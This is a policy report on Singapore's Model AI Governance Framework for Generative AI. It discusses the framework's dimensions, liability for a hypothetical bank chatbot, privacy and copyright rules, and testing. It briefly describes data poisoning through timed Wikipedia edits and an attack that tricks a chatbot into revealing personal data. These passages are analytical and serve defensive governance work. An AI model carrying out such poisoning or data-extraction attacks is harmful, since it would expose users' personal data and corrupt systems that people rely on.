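# The nine dimensions of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI

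## What the framework is and how its nine dimensions fit together

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* is a set of voluntary recommendations for developing, deploying and overseeing generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images or other media. Two Singapore bodies, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation, published it on 30 May 2024. They grouped the recommendations under nine headings, called dimensions, and wrote them for companies, governments and researchers.

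IMDA is the government agency in charge of the digital economy. It says its role is to develop digital industry, regulate areas such as data and digital infrastructure, and try to keep anyone from falling behind as life moves online. The AI Verify Foundation is its non-profit subsidiary. Singapore launched the Foundation in 2023 to bring companies and open-source developers together to work on tools for testing AI, and by May 2026 it had more than 250 corporate members, according to the Singapore government's *NAIS update*, a revision of the country's National AI Strategy. IMDA and the Foundation thank Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for their feedback on the draft framework, along with film and record-industry associations, the US Department of Commerce and several dozen others.

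"Model" in the title means a template, not an AI model. A model framework describes good practice that an organisation may copy, adapt or ignore. It creates no duty, so organisations cannot be inspected for compliance or penalised for a breach. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation write at one point that the framework "requires" all stakeholders to do their part, but they attach no consequence to refusing. On its web page for the framework, the Foundation refers to practical suggestions and initial steps. When an MP asked in February 2026 how the government would audit AI models for compliance with the Model AI Governance Framework, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, MDDI (2026), replied that testing standards were still developing and that it had sought to give practical support.

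Ordinary law still applies, so a company that trains a model on personal data must obey the data protection statute. But Singapore has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act, a comprehensive 2024 law that sorts AI systems by risk and bans some. In *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*, Chee (2026) contrasts Singapore's voluntary frameworks and sector rules with the EU's law and China's several binding regulations.

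### From the 2019 framework to the 2024 text

Before the 2024 text, IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission, Singapore's privacy regulator, issued a first Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019, and a second edition followed in January 2020. Both editions offered individual companies guidance on responsibly deploying what Singapore now calls traditional AI, meaning models that make predictions from historical data, such as a decision tree that scores loan applicants.

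Generative AI worsened some existing risks, such as bias, and added new ones. For example, a chatbot can state falsehoods fluently (hallucination) or reproduce copyrighted work. IMDA, the Foundation and the company Aicadium set out these concerns in a discussion paper in June 2023. IMDA and the Foundation published a draft framework on 16 January 2024, took comments until 15 March and issued the final text on 30 May. The final text kept the draft's nine headings and most of the wording under them.

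IMDA and the Foundation folded the older framework's advice into the third of the nine dimensions, on trusted development and deployment, and expanded it there. The 2024 text is much wider in scope, because guidance that once made up a whole framework is now only part of one dimension.

### The companies in the chain, and what they can control

Generative AI usually reaches a person through several firms. A model developer trains the model. An application deployer turns it into a product, such as a customer-service chatbot for a bank, and offers it to the public. A cloud provider often hosts the product. The end-user, the customer who types in a question, also has a few responsibilities, such as following the terms of use.

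IMDA and the Foundation acknowledge that the firm that builds an application and the firm that offers it can be different, but for simplicity they call both the "application deployer". If a software house builds a chatbot and a bank runs it, the two therefore have to work out between themselves who does what. IMDA made finer distinctions two years later in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the revised version of which separates platform providers from the firms that build systems and applications.

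A deployer's options also depend on how much of the model it gets. With a closed model, the developer keeps the whole model and the deployer sends requests to the developer's service. With an open-weights model, the deployer can download the parameters, which are the numbers set during training, but not the training data or code. It can then run the model on its own machines and alter it. "Open-source" is used more strictly here than in much of the industry. It means that the developer releases everything needed to retrain the model from scratch, including the original dataset, the training method and the documentation. Hardly any model qualifies. IMDA and the Foundation cite Dolly and BLOOMZ as coming close, and they class Meta's Llama 2 as open-weights only.

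Responsibility depends partly on whether a model is open-weight or closed. A bank that downloads an open-weight model can strengthen or remove the developer's safety training without the developer knowing, while a bank that rents a closed model has much less ability to do either.

### The nine dimensions

| Dimension | What IMDA and the Foundation recommend | Chiefly addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Divide responsibility along the chain according to control, and protect end-users where the division leaves gaps | Both |
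| 2. Data | Clarify how privacy and copyright rules apply to training data, and enlarge the supply of good datasets | Governments |
| 3. Trusted Development and Deployment | Adopt common safety practices, evaluate models and disclose the essentials in a standard form | Companies |
| 4. Incident Reporting | Open channels for reporting flaws and failures, and act on the reports | Companies |
| 5. Testing and Assurance | Bring in independent testers who work to common standards | Both |
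| 6. Security | Design security into every stage, and develop tools against attacks on the model itself | Companies |
| 7. Content Provenance | Show people where content came from and whether AI made or edited it | Both |
| 8. Safety and Alignment R&D | Speed up research into keeping models in line with human intentions, and share the work across countries | Governments |
| 9. AI for Public Good | Widen access to AI, improve public services, train workers and limit the use of energy and water | Both |

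IMDA and the Foundation do not assign the dimensions to parties, so the last column names the party they most often ask to act on each one. They borrow much of their advice from older industries, including cloud computing and insurance.

IMDA and the Foundation want readers to take the nine dimensions "in totality" because the problems are interconnected and no single measure will solve them. For example, a bank can answer for its chatbot (the first dimension) only if the developer has told it how the model was trained and tested (the third). Outside testers can check the developer's account (the fifth), but for now they will mostly run the same tests as the developer, and IMDA and the Foundation concede that today's tests fall far short of a robust assessment. Better tests have to come from research (the eighth). Until they do, some faults will reach the bank's customers, and someone has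 to receive reports of them and fix them (the fourth).

The ninth dimension is less closely connected to the others. Incident reports, for example, would be just as useful if governments did not retrain workers. The dimension's presence makes more sense given that IMDA promotes industry and digital inclusion as well as regulating, so it was unlikely to write a framework about risk alone.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations later used the same nine headings, in the same order, in a guide to generative AI for policymakers. ASEAN (2025) calls them "ecosystem dimensions" and gives different advice under them, because it addresses policymakers at the regional level and leaves out national recommendations. Under accountability, for instance, it proposes forums where developers, cloud providers, regulators and civil society could agree on what shared responsibility involves. Singapore leads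 ASEAN's working group on AI governance, so the match is better evidence of Singapore's influence in the region than of ten governments arriving independently at the same scheme.

### Does the framework distinguish high risks from low ones?

A company given nine dimensions to consider together still has to work out where to start, and whether a tool for summarising meetings needs as much care as one for screening job applicants. BSA, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM and Salesforce, raised this point in the consultation, writing that the draft "does not explicitly mention a risk-based approach" (BSA, 2024). It asked IMDA to recommend risk management programmes and to concentrate them on high-risk uses, which it defined as systems that make consequential decisions about a person's access to things like housing, jobs, credit or healthcare. It wanted full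 impact assessments only for those uses.

BSA's members would benefit from a narrower scope because much office software would fall outside it. The reasoning is still sound, because the same model can be harmless in one application and dangerous in another, and documenting the harmless application wastes effort.

BSA was right that the January draft, the Singapore government's *Proposed Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), does not use the phrase "risk-based approach", and neither does the final text. But its objection is only partly fair in substance. In the final text, IMDA and the Foundation call it a crucial step to consider the context of use and conduct a risk assessment. They suggest stricter accuracy requirements for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis. They also say that governments will need to know more about models with implications for national security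 or society, and that policymakers could define risk thresholds above which extra oversight would apply. All of this was already in the draft when BSA objected.

Neither version of the framework sets a threshold or names a measure for identifying high-risk models, so a company cannot use it to determine whether its model is high-risk. Neither version gives a method for carrying out the risk assessment.

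BSA also differs from the sentence about thresholds in that it would classify uses rather than models. A small model that rejects job applicants is high-risk by BSA's test but would probably fall below any threshold for advanced models, while a very capable model that drafts emails would exceed the threshold but not be high-risk by BSA's test. Neither test makes the other redundant. Classifying by use works well when a deployer has one purpose in mind, but badly for a general-purpose model whose developer cannot foresee what people will do with it.

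### Where the framework stands in 2026

Singapore has since written the method that the 2024 framework lacks, but for AI agents, which are systems that plan and take actions over several steps, such as changing a customer record or making a payment. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched IMDA's framework for agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. Its four dimensions are limiting the risks in advance, keeping humans accountable, putting technical controls in place, and equipping end-users to use agents responsibly. It addresses only organisations that deploy agents, whereas the 2024 framework addresses a whole ecosystem.

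In it, IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact and lists what raises each. Impact grows if an agent can write to a database instead of only reading it, or if nobody can undo its actions. Likelihood grows with the agent's autonomy and the complexity of the task. In one case study, Dayos, a Singapore automation company, scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review it. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This approach is close to what BSA had asked for in 2024.

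The agentic framework supplements the 2024 one. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), MDDI traces it to the 2020 framework, and IMDA says more generally that it builds on the agency's earlier model frameworks. Both the 2024 and agentic frameworks are voluntary, but a company that deploys an AI agent has reason to consult both because the agents covered run on generative models.

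Members of Parliament have asked how long this voluntary approach will last. Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger a move from voluntary code to enforceable standards for agents in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) answered on 6 May without naming a trigger. It said that uses and safeguards were still evolving, and that it would watch how each sector deployed agents and adjust the framework as necessary. In its strategy update two weeks later, the Singapore government promised not to hesitate to legislate "where necessary and effective", and explained that it finds it useful to test its assumptions through voluntary frameworks first. It also said it was assessing the need for "horizontal" legislation, meaning one AI law across all sectors.

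Alex Yeo followed up on that promise by asking which thresholds would make a high-risk deployment warrant regulation, and whether the ministry would mandate human oversight of automated decisions that materially affect people. On 7 July MDDI (2026) replied that the need for regulation depends on how people deploy the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures deal with that harm. It gave no threshold and made no commitment on human oversight. As an example of the government moving to binding rules, it cited a law Parliament had passed against digitally manipulated content of election candidates, a specific harm that ministers judged existing law did not cover. The ministry added that sector guidelines may not be meant for compliance at first but give regulators feedback for later policy. When a third MP asked in August about mandatory requirements, MDDI (2026) referred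 him to the July answer.

These replies are vague, but all three of the July criteria concern uses and harms rather than a model's capability, so on this point the ministry is closer to BSA than to the framework's own sentence about model thresholds. The election law suggests that any binding rules may well address one harm at a time. The tone shifted in September, when Teo said that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's, as Lee (2026) reported in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*. By 6 October, the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses as systems grow more autonomous, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

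## Accountability: dividing responsibility and paying for harm

The first dimension covers which of the firms behind a generative AI product must prevent harm, and who pays if harm happens anyway. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation propose that, before release, each firm accept the duties that match what it controls. If harm still occurs, end-users would be protected by developers' promises to bear certain losses, by liability law that makes claims easier to prove, and perhaps by no-fault insurance.

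In a hypothetical case, a Singapore bank downloads an open-weights model, trains it further on transcripts from its call centre, and runs it as a customer-service chatbot on servers rented from a cloud provider. A customer asks whether she can cash in a fixed-term investment early without a charge. The chatbot says she can, so she cashes it in and is charged S$8,000.

### How cloud companies and their customers divide security

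Cloud companies faced a similar problem years before generative AI. The provider controls the physical security of the data centre, while the customer decides which of its employees get the administrator's password. Google, Microsoft and Amazon therefore publish shared responsibility models, which set out the security duties of each side.

The division of responsibility depends on what the customer rents. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes the usual arrangements. A customer that rents bare infrastructure manages the operating system and everything running on it, while the provider manages the machines, storage and network. A customer that subscribes to a finished product such as ChatGPT leaves nearly all the technical work to the provider, but still trains its staff and decides what data they may enter.

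If thieves copy the bank's customer records, investigators can often tell who failed in their duty. The bank is probably at fault if nobody had updated the operating system, and the provider if a flaw let one tenant of a shared machine read another's data.

IMDA and the Foundation see value in extending this approach to AI. They note that cloud providers have begun to do so for security, citing Microsoft. They recommend something similar for other safety concerns but do not list the concerns or the duties. The division may also need to vary with the type of model. Their one example of a duty is that deployers of open models should download them from reputable platforms, in case someone has tampered with a copy.

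CCIA (2024), a trade association of communications and technology firms, objected to the phrase "reputable platforms" in the draft. It argued that countries disagree about who is reputable, that IMDA might have to take sides between foreign suppliers, and that the criteria could turn into a certification scheme. The final text keeps the phrase. CCIA read it as a judgement on the developer's reputation, but IMDA and the Foundation were worried about altered files. A deployer can detect altered files without ranking suppliers by reputation, by checking the developer's cryptographic signature, which CoSAI lists among a model provider's duties.

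IMDA and the Foundation ask model developers to lead in working out how to divide responsibility, saying that developers know most about their own models and how others deploy them. BSA agreed that developers were well placed to lead but said they don't know enough about deployment. It did not want leading to mean carrying most of the duties. BSA said that deployers should manage the risk when they put a model to a high-risk use the developer never designed it for.

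The final text still describes developers as knowing how their models are deployed. Developers of closed models have some of this knowledge, because deployers' requests pass through their service. The developer of the bank's model has hardly any, and may not know that the bank uses it.

### A detailed division, applied to the bank

IMDA and the Foundation left the details to be worked out gradually, and CoSAI has since worked out many of them. It divides an AI system into five layers, breaks each layer into components, and wants exactly one accountable party for each component. It treats a company that runs an open model on rented servers as the customer with the most control and the most responsibility. For the bank, responsibility is divided roughly as follows.

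| Layer | What it includes in the bank's case | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | The purposes the chatbot may serve, staff training, compliance with banking rules | Bank |
| Information | The data the chatbot can reach, such as schedules of charges | Bank |
| Application | Instructions to the model, document search, checks on answers | Bank |
| Platform | Operating system, software that runs the model, filters, monitoring | Bank, except that the cloud provider answers for machines, storage and network |
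| Model | Choice of model, licensing and safe deployment | Bank, except that the developer answers for built-in guardrails |

Most of this fits what the bank controls, except at the model layer. CoSAI lists the customer's full accountability for training data governance and model behaviour among the risks of running a model on rented servers. Elsewhere in the same document, it makes the model provider responsible for checking, testing and documenting training data. The two statements are hard to reconcile with a rule of one accountable party. The bank also cannot govern data that the developer has never shown it, so making it accountable for that data departs from the principle that duties follow control.

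### Who controls a wrong answer?

A deeper problem with the cloud analogy is that a model's answer depends on its original training, any later adaptation and the prompt all at once, whereas each cloud security control is usually the responsibility of one party.

Suppose investigators look into the S$8,000 answer and find that the developer's model tends to fill gaps with plausible guesses, and that the bank's transcripts predate the charge. The bank had also instructed the chatbot to answer directly instead of referring people to staff, and the customer never said which investment she held. Correcting any one of these might have produced the right answer. Only the cloud provider, whose servers worked as they should, clearly did not contribute to the error.

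CCIA had asked for end-users to be accountable because developers may have little control over someone who uses a well-designed system maliciously. According to a note in the final text, end-users have responsibilities of their own. Neither CCIA's argument nor the note is a reason to hold the bank's customer responsible, who asked a vague question in good faith.

CoSAI partly addresses the problem of shared causes. In its worked example, an attacker tricks a chatbot into revealing personal data, and four parties share responsibility. The model provider is responsible for the model's known weakness to such tricks, the platform provider for limiting the damage, the application developer for filters and access controls, and the deploying organisation for deciding what data the chatbot could reach. CoSAI aims to replace arguments about fault with a list of the controls that failed and who must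 repair each one.

This keeps the analogy useful for assigning work, but not for deciding how four parties should divide the cost of compensation. CoSAI leaves liability and remedies to regulation and contracts. The analogy also helps little when every party did its duty and the model still produced a false answer, which can happen because its outputs are probabilistic.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, took a simpler approach in the AI risk guidelines it issued for all financial institutions on 7 October 2026. The guidelines make an institution accountable for the AI in the services it delivers, even if a third party developed or operates it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). Singapore's July 2026 guidelines similarly make deployers primarily responsible.

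MAS expects boards and senior managers to oversee AI risks, and it lets firms tailor their approach to their risk profiles (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives 7 October 2027 as the start date for the expectations on oversight and risk management systems, and 7 October 2028 for those on controls over an AI system's life cycle. MAS also plans to consult the industry in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents, according to Tan's *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (2026).

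The bank could not defend itself to MAS by blaming the model's developer. In the November 2025 draft, relying on vendors, cloud services or open-source models did not reduce a firm's accountability, according to *Singapore*, a note on the consultation by the law firm Bird & Bird. MAS also expected due diligence, contractual protections, contingency plans and continuing oversight of third-party AI. Contractual protection is hard to get from a developer whose model the bank downloaded, so the bank would have to rely more on its own testing. These supervisory expectations do not give the customer a way to recover her money, though.

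### Whom do developers' indemnities protect?

Contracts between companies are one way to cover losses after harm. In an indemnity, one party promises to bear another's losses from specified claims. IMDA and the Foundation name Adobe, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as developers that had begun to bear certain risks, such as third-party copyright claims over the use of their AI products.

The indemnities on offer mainly protect businesses, although IMDA and the Foundation present indemnities as a way to cover end-users better. In its Copilot Copyright Commitment, announced in September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers against copyright suits over its Copilot products and their output, and to pay any judgment or settlement, as long as the customers kept the built-in filters on. Such a promise would protect a bank if a publisher sued it for copyright infringement,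 but it would not help the bank's customer, because it is not made to her and her loss has nothing to do with copyright.

The bank in this case probably has no indemnity, because it downloaded its model under a public licence. Such a licence can even require the user to indemnify the developer, as Meta's licence for Llama 2 does for third-party claims arising from the user's use of the model.

IMDA and the Foundation also infer that developers who offer indemnities implicitly acknowledge responsibility for their training data and for how people use their models. That is a lot to infer from a sales term, because a developer can promise to pay customers' legal costs to reassure those who might not buy otherwise, and still deny in court that its training infringed anyone's copyright.

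### Making claims easier to prove

The customer's remaining option is a legal claim, most obviously against the bank. In May 2026, the MP Cai Yinzhou asked whether existing law could deal with serious harm from language models when the risk persists despite reasonable precautions. He also asked whether the government was considering strict liability, under which a party must pay for harm even without proof that it was careless. MDDI (2026) replied on 7 May that courts can apply existing principles of contract and tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. It said it shared his concerns and would keep studying whether there are accountability gaps that need new legal measures.

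On the facts so far, the customer has a decent case. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger 812.02 Canadian dollars after the airline's chatbot contradicted its policy on bereavement fares. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. CoSAI uses the case to illustrate consumer protection. Singapore's courts need not follow the decision, but the situations are similar because in both, a company's chatbot misstated the company's terms.

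Her case would be weaker if the bank had tested the chatbot thoroughly, kept its documents current and told users to confirm charges with staff. A court might then find that the bank was not negligent, and she would need a claim under her contract with the bank. This is the gap Cai asked about.

IMDA and the Foundation think governments should consider updating the law so that people can get redress for emerging risks more easily, much as buyers of physical products can. They cite two EU proposals. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality. A claimant would have had less to prove about how an AI system caused her loss, and the defendant could have tried to show that it did not. According to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's history of the file, national courts could also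 have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage.

Under such a rule, the bank's customer would not have had to trace the wrong answer through the model's training and the bank's adaptation of it. She would still have had to show some fault by the bank, so a careful bank would have had a defence. Disclosure would have helped her less, because a chatbot that answers questions about charges would probably not count as high-risk.

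CCIA asked IMDA to remove both EU examples because neither was law yet and nobody knew how they would affect innovation or consumers, but the final text kept them. CCIA's caution looks justified for the AI Liability Directive. A European Parliament committee called the directive premature and unnecessary in May 2025, and the Commission formally withdrew it that October. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement and would consider a new proposal or another approach, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*.

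The other example, the revised Product Liability Directive, did become law in 2024, and EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It holds manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly counts software as a product. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted data, but not purely financial losses, so the customer could not use it to recover the S$8,000 even if Singapore adopted the same rules.

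### No-fault insurance and its missing terms

IMDA and the Foundation expect that these measures will not cover every harm, and they suggest no-fault insurance as a possible safety net. Such insurance pays for a loss regardless of who caused it. They cite its use for some motor accident claims in the United States and say the idea "warrants further study" for AI.

This is the only layer that could pay the customer when everyone took reasonable care. Whether it would pay depends on who funds it, what triggers a payment and how much it pays, but IMDA and the Foundation don't specify any of these. American motor schemes specify all three. In New York, vehicle owners fund the cover through compulsory premiums, an injury in a motor accident triggers a payment, and basic cover pays up to $50,000 a person. It covers medical bills and lost earnings, but not losses from a bad bargain.

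Each of those terms is harder to set for AI. An open-weights developer may not charge the bank, so a levy on model sales would not cover it. A levy on deployers would be easier to collect, but careful banks would subsidise careless ones unless each bank's premiums reflected its record.

Deciding what triggers a payment is the hardest part. A car crash is easy to see, but here someone would have to establish that the chatbot's answer was false, that the customer relied on it and that she would otherwise have kept the investment. Those are many of the questions a court would ask, apart from fault. A looser trigger might lead to payments for investments that simply did badly after a chatbot mentioned them. A cap would limit the cost and could easily cover S$8,000, but it would leave out the people with the largest losses.

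Losses from AI may also happen at the same time, because one flaw in a popular model can affect many banks' customers in the same week. Motor accidents, by contrast, are mostly independent. A fund that prices its cover as if AI losses were independent too could run out of money.

CCIA called both indemnities and insurance premature. It argued that the parties' roles were not yet settled, and that nobody had studied the risks, or the differences in what each party knows, closely enough to allocate losses. It preferred to make developers responsible for correcting faults instead of giving users a right to redress. Correcting the chatbot would protect later customers but would not repay the one who had already lost money. CCIA's doubts about roles and risks would be a strong case against a compulsory scheme, but the final text only suggests studying one, and they are a weaker case against that.

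Since then, some private insurers have begun to cover AI losses, while others have sought to exclude them. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses that businesses suffer when their AI tools underperform. That November, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

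So a bank cannot assume that its ordinary policy covers its chatbot, and specialist cover may not fill the gap. Armilla's product pays if a system performs worse than the buyer could have expected at the start. A chatbot that has always been wrong 5% of the time has not got worse, so the product may not cover its wrong answer to the customer. A bank can absorb S$8,000 without insurance, but a small firm whose chatbot gives the same wrong answer to a thousand customers may not be able to compensate them.

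## Data, disclosure, testing and safety research

The model gave the wrong S$8,000 answer partly because the bank had trained it on outdated call transcripts. Better data might have prevented the error, and a good test might have caught it before a customer did. The second, third, fifth and eighth dimensions cover the earlier stage, when firms build a model and someone has to judge whether it is fit to use.

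### Data: how privacy law applies

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation want businesses to know which data they may use to train models. Personal data and copyright works are contentious, and a developer that scrapes the web usually collects both. The two organisations ask governments to explain how existing privacy law applies to generative AI, including when a firm needs consent to use personal data and which exceptions it can rely on.

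Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) issued advisory guidelines on the use of personal data in generative AI development on 20 July 2026, after a consultation that drew 40 responses. The guidelines are not law, but they show how the regulator interprets the Personal Data Protection Act, which is binding. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia expects them to play a key role in deciding whether a company has breached the Act (*Navigating the Collection and Use of Personal Data in Generative AI Development*, 2026).

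The bank's transcripts are what the PDPC calls user data, meaning data that people give a firm or generate by using its services. Before training on them, the bank should check whether the Act's exceptions for business improvement and research let it do so without consent. If no exception applies, it has to ask customers for consent. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), telling them that their data may serve "new product development" is not enough for large-scale training or fine-tuning. The notice has to mention AI model development and make clear which data the bank will use, how it will use them, and what the model does. The bank also can't require consent to training as a condition of service, beyond what is reasonable for providing that service.

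Xinhua's headline, *Singapore requires consent for reuse of user data in GenAI development* (2026), therefore overstates the rule. Customers' control over their data will depend largely on how broadly firms interpret the business improvement exception.

Scraped data falls under another exception, which covers publicly available personal data. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026), a developer can collect personal data without consent from pages that anyone can open. If a page has a paywall or login, the developer must consider the barrier's purpose, whom it keeps out, how many steps it takes to get past, and whether the same data is openly available elsewhere. In arguable cases, the developer must write down its reasoning and show it to the PDPC on request. The PDPC advises people who don't want their data scraped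 to put up barriers, but this is little help to those whose details were posted by someone else.

The PDPC distinguishes model providers, system providers and system deployers, and makes deployers primarily responsible for choosing systems that meet their duties under the Act. One organisation can have several roles, as the bank probably does because it retrains the model it deploys. Customers can still ask to see or correct their data after training. A trained model doesn't store data as editable records, so the PDPC encourages firms to remove inaccurate data before the next training run and to consider filtering the model's output until then.

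IMDA and the Foundation also see potential in privacy-enhancing technologies, which let firms use data while keeping it confidential. Anonymisation is the oldest of these, and anonymised data falls outside the Act. Call transcripts are hard to anonymise well, because others may recognise a customer from her story even without her name. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model on their own machines and exchange only the resulting updates. Synthetic data consists of artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. The PDPC issued a guide to federated learning and updated its guide to synthetic data in July 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA and PDPC publish guides relating to generative AI* (2026).

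### Data: copyright and shared datasets

IMDA and the Foundation take no side on copyright. They report that rights holders want payment, licensing and a way to opt out of exceptions for data mining, while others argue that training does not copy a work's creative expression. They also say that asking every owner for permission is impractical and that leaving works out of the training data can make models worse. They recommend that policymakers bring everyone involved into an open dialogue.

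Singapore law has mostly settled whether copyrighted works can be used as training data. The Copyright Act 2021 lets commercial and non-commercial users copy works for computational data analysis, which includes training machine-learning models, without the owners' permission. Users must have lawful access to the works; BSA gives the example of not circumventing a paywall. A website's terms of use cannot remove this right. IMDA and the Foundation do not mention the exception in their passage on copyright, so a reader could think the question is still open.

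BSA asked the government to keep the exception. CCIA asked IMDA to delete the draft's "clause about seeking consent from copyright owners", since Singapore's law requires no such consent. But the sentence CCIA quoted was only an observation that consent was starting to raise concerns. The final text keeps that sentence and adds a mention of remuneration and licensing. The wording doesn't change anyone's rights, and it makes sense in a document that also addresses countries without such an exception.

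A developer has to satisfy both data protection and copyright law. The PDPC allows that some paywalled personal data may count as publicly available, but a developer that bypasses the paywall to copy an article would lose the copyright exception, which covers only copying done for analysis. If a model reproduces a song lyric for a user, the ordinary infringement rules apply, and BSA considers them sufficient.

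IMDA and the Foundation ask developers to label data consistently and clean it, and they warn about data poisoning. For example, an attacker who knows when a developer will copy Wikipedia can insert false text just beforehand, and the text will remain in the developer's copy even if moderators undo the edit minutes later. IMDA and the Foundation also want more shared reference datasets, similar to the reference standards that drug companies test against. They suggest that governments work with local communities on representative data, for example in languages with little text online. A small country has an interest in this because foreign developers have little commercial reason to collect good Malay or Tamil data.

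### Safety practices and the "food label"

In the third dimension, IMDA and the Foundation leave the choice of safety measures to developers and deployers but describe several that have become common. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Deployers can filter inputs and outputs, put a few worked examples in the prompt, and use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up trusted documents and passes them to the model with the question. If the bank's chatbot had retrieved the current schedule of charges, the outdated transcripts would have mattered less.

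Developers would then disclose what they had done in a standard form, which IMDA and the Foundation compare to a food label. They suggest seven items to disclose, and want either the industry to agree on a baseline or governments and third parties to help set one. Developers could withhold proprietary details and anything that would help people game the system. IMDA and the Foundation do not specify what extra information governments should get about high-risk models.

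Two years later, IMDA published the voluntary *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, which apply the idea to applications because most people encounter generative AI through them. IMDA asks deployers to publish a Chatbot Info Card that answers four questions drawn from interviews with local users. The card contains much of the same information as the 2024 label.

| 2024 label, for models | 2026 card, for chatbots |
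|---|---|
| Data used in training | No direct counterpart |
| Training infrastructure and environmental impact | No counterpart |
| Evaluation results | How reliable and safe is it? A description of testing will do, without scores |
| Mitigations and safety measures | How reliable and safe is it? |
| Risks and limitations | How reliable and safe is it? What can it be used for? |
| Intended use | What can it be used for? |
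| User data protection | How will my data be used and protected? |
| No counterpart | How can I report a problem? |

A bank's customer could not act on most of the items the card omits, but they matter to the bank, which needs to know how the developer trained the model before building on it. The card therefore cannot replace the label, and IMDA still expects model providers to give deployers the information they need. A deployer need only disclose what is reasonably available to it and does not have to vouch for the developer's internal tests.

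The recommended minimum is one substantive disclosure under each question on the card. For example, a card could warn that the chatbot makes factual errors and that users should verify important answers. A statement such as "We take safety seriously" does not count. Deployers should also show a short safety statement and a link to the card at first use, and keep the card easy to reach from inside the chatbot. Chatbots that only employees use are out of scope.

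Such a card might have led the bank's customer to check with staff. It might also have helped the bank argue that it had warned her. IMDA hopes the public will hold deployers to the commitments they publish, but this works poorly against a deployer that commits to very little.

Google, Meta, the banks DBS and OCBC, and Singapore Airlines are among the organisations that intend to use the guidelines as a reference over the following year, according to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026). This is a weaker commitment than publishing an info card. The MP Cassandra Lee asked whether the government would make baseline disclosures mandatory for sensitive uses, such as those involving healthcare, children or personal data. On 8 September, MDDI (2026) called the guidelines a voluntary baseline and said it would consider the factors it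 had listed in July, but it did not commit to a mandate.

### What benchmarks and red teaming miss

A label is only as informative as the tests behind it, and developers mainly use two kinds. A benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, while in red teaming people try to make the model misbehave. IMDA and the Foundation list several weaknesses in current testing. Most tests measure a model's visible performance more than its underlying safety. Few tools exist for testing models that handle images or sound as well as text, or for finding dangerous capabilities. Testers often adapt a test to one model, which makes the results hard to compare with those of other models.

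The Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI cites its publishers' October 2023 catalogue of evaluations as a starting point for testing. The catalogue covers robustness, factuality, bias, toxicity and data governance. The framework also suggests a baseline set of required safety tests, with stricter ones for particular sectors.

CCIA objected that red teaming takes many hours of skilled work and that applying it to every model regardless of risk would discourage innovation. It also asked IMDA to name the specific harms that developers should test for, because governments have experts in fields such as biology and chemistry that most technology firms lack. This is a fair request, since a red team without a biologist may not recognise a dangerous answer. CCIA's request that firms not be liable for identifying harms without clear official guidance is harder to accept, because it would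 weaken their incentive to look for problems that nobody in government has thought of.

### Testing and assurance: how to test, and who should do it

The fifth dimension calls for third-party testing, which finance and healthcare already use. IMDA and the Foundation propose to begin with common benchmarks and shared software, and to turn the mature parts into formal standards through bodies such as ISO/IEC and IEEE. Robustness and fairness would form the first baseline. They also want a pool of qualified testers who are independent of the firms they test, and eventually an accreditation scheme to confirm the testers' independence and competence.

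BSA argued for internal testing. It said that standards were too immature to justify requiring external tests, and that external testing would raise concerns about trade secrets. BSA considered internal testing the more powerful tool for finding and reducing risks because a separate team of employees could examine a system without raising those concerns. It asked IMDA not to suggest that companies should always use external testers.

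The final text does not suggest that. IMDA and the Foundation call third-party testing valuable and say its scope should complement internal testing. BSA is probably right that insiders find more faults, because they know the system and can test it every day. But the bank's customers cannot know whether an internal team found a serious fault and argued unsuccessfully for delaying the launch. Independent testing addresses that problem, and a confidentiality agreement can deal with much of the concern about trade secrets.

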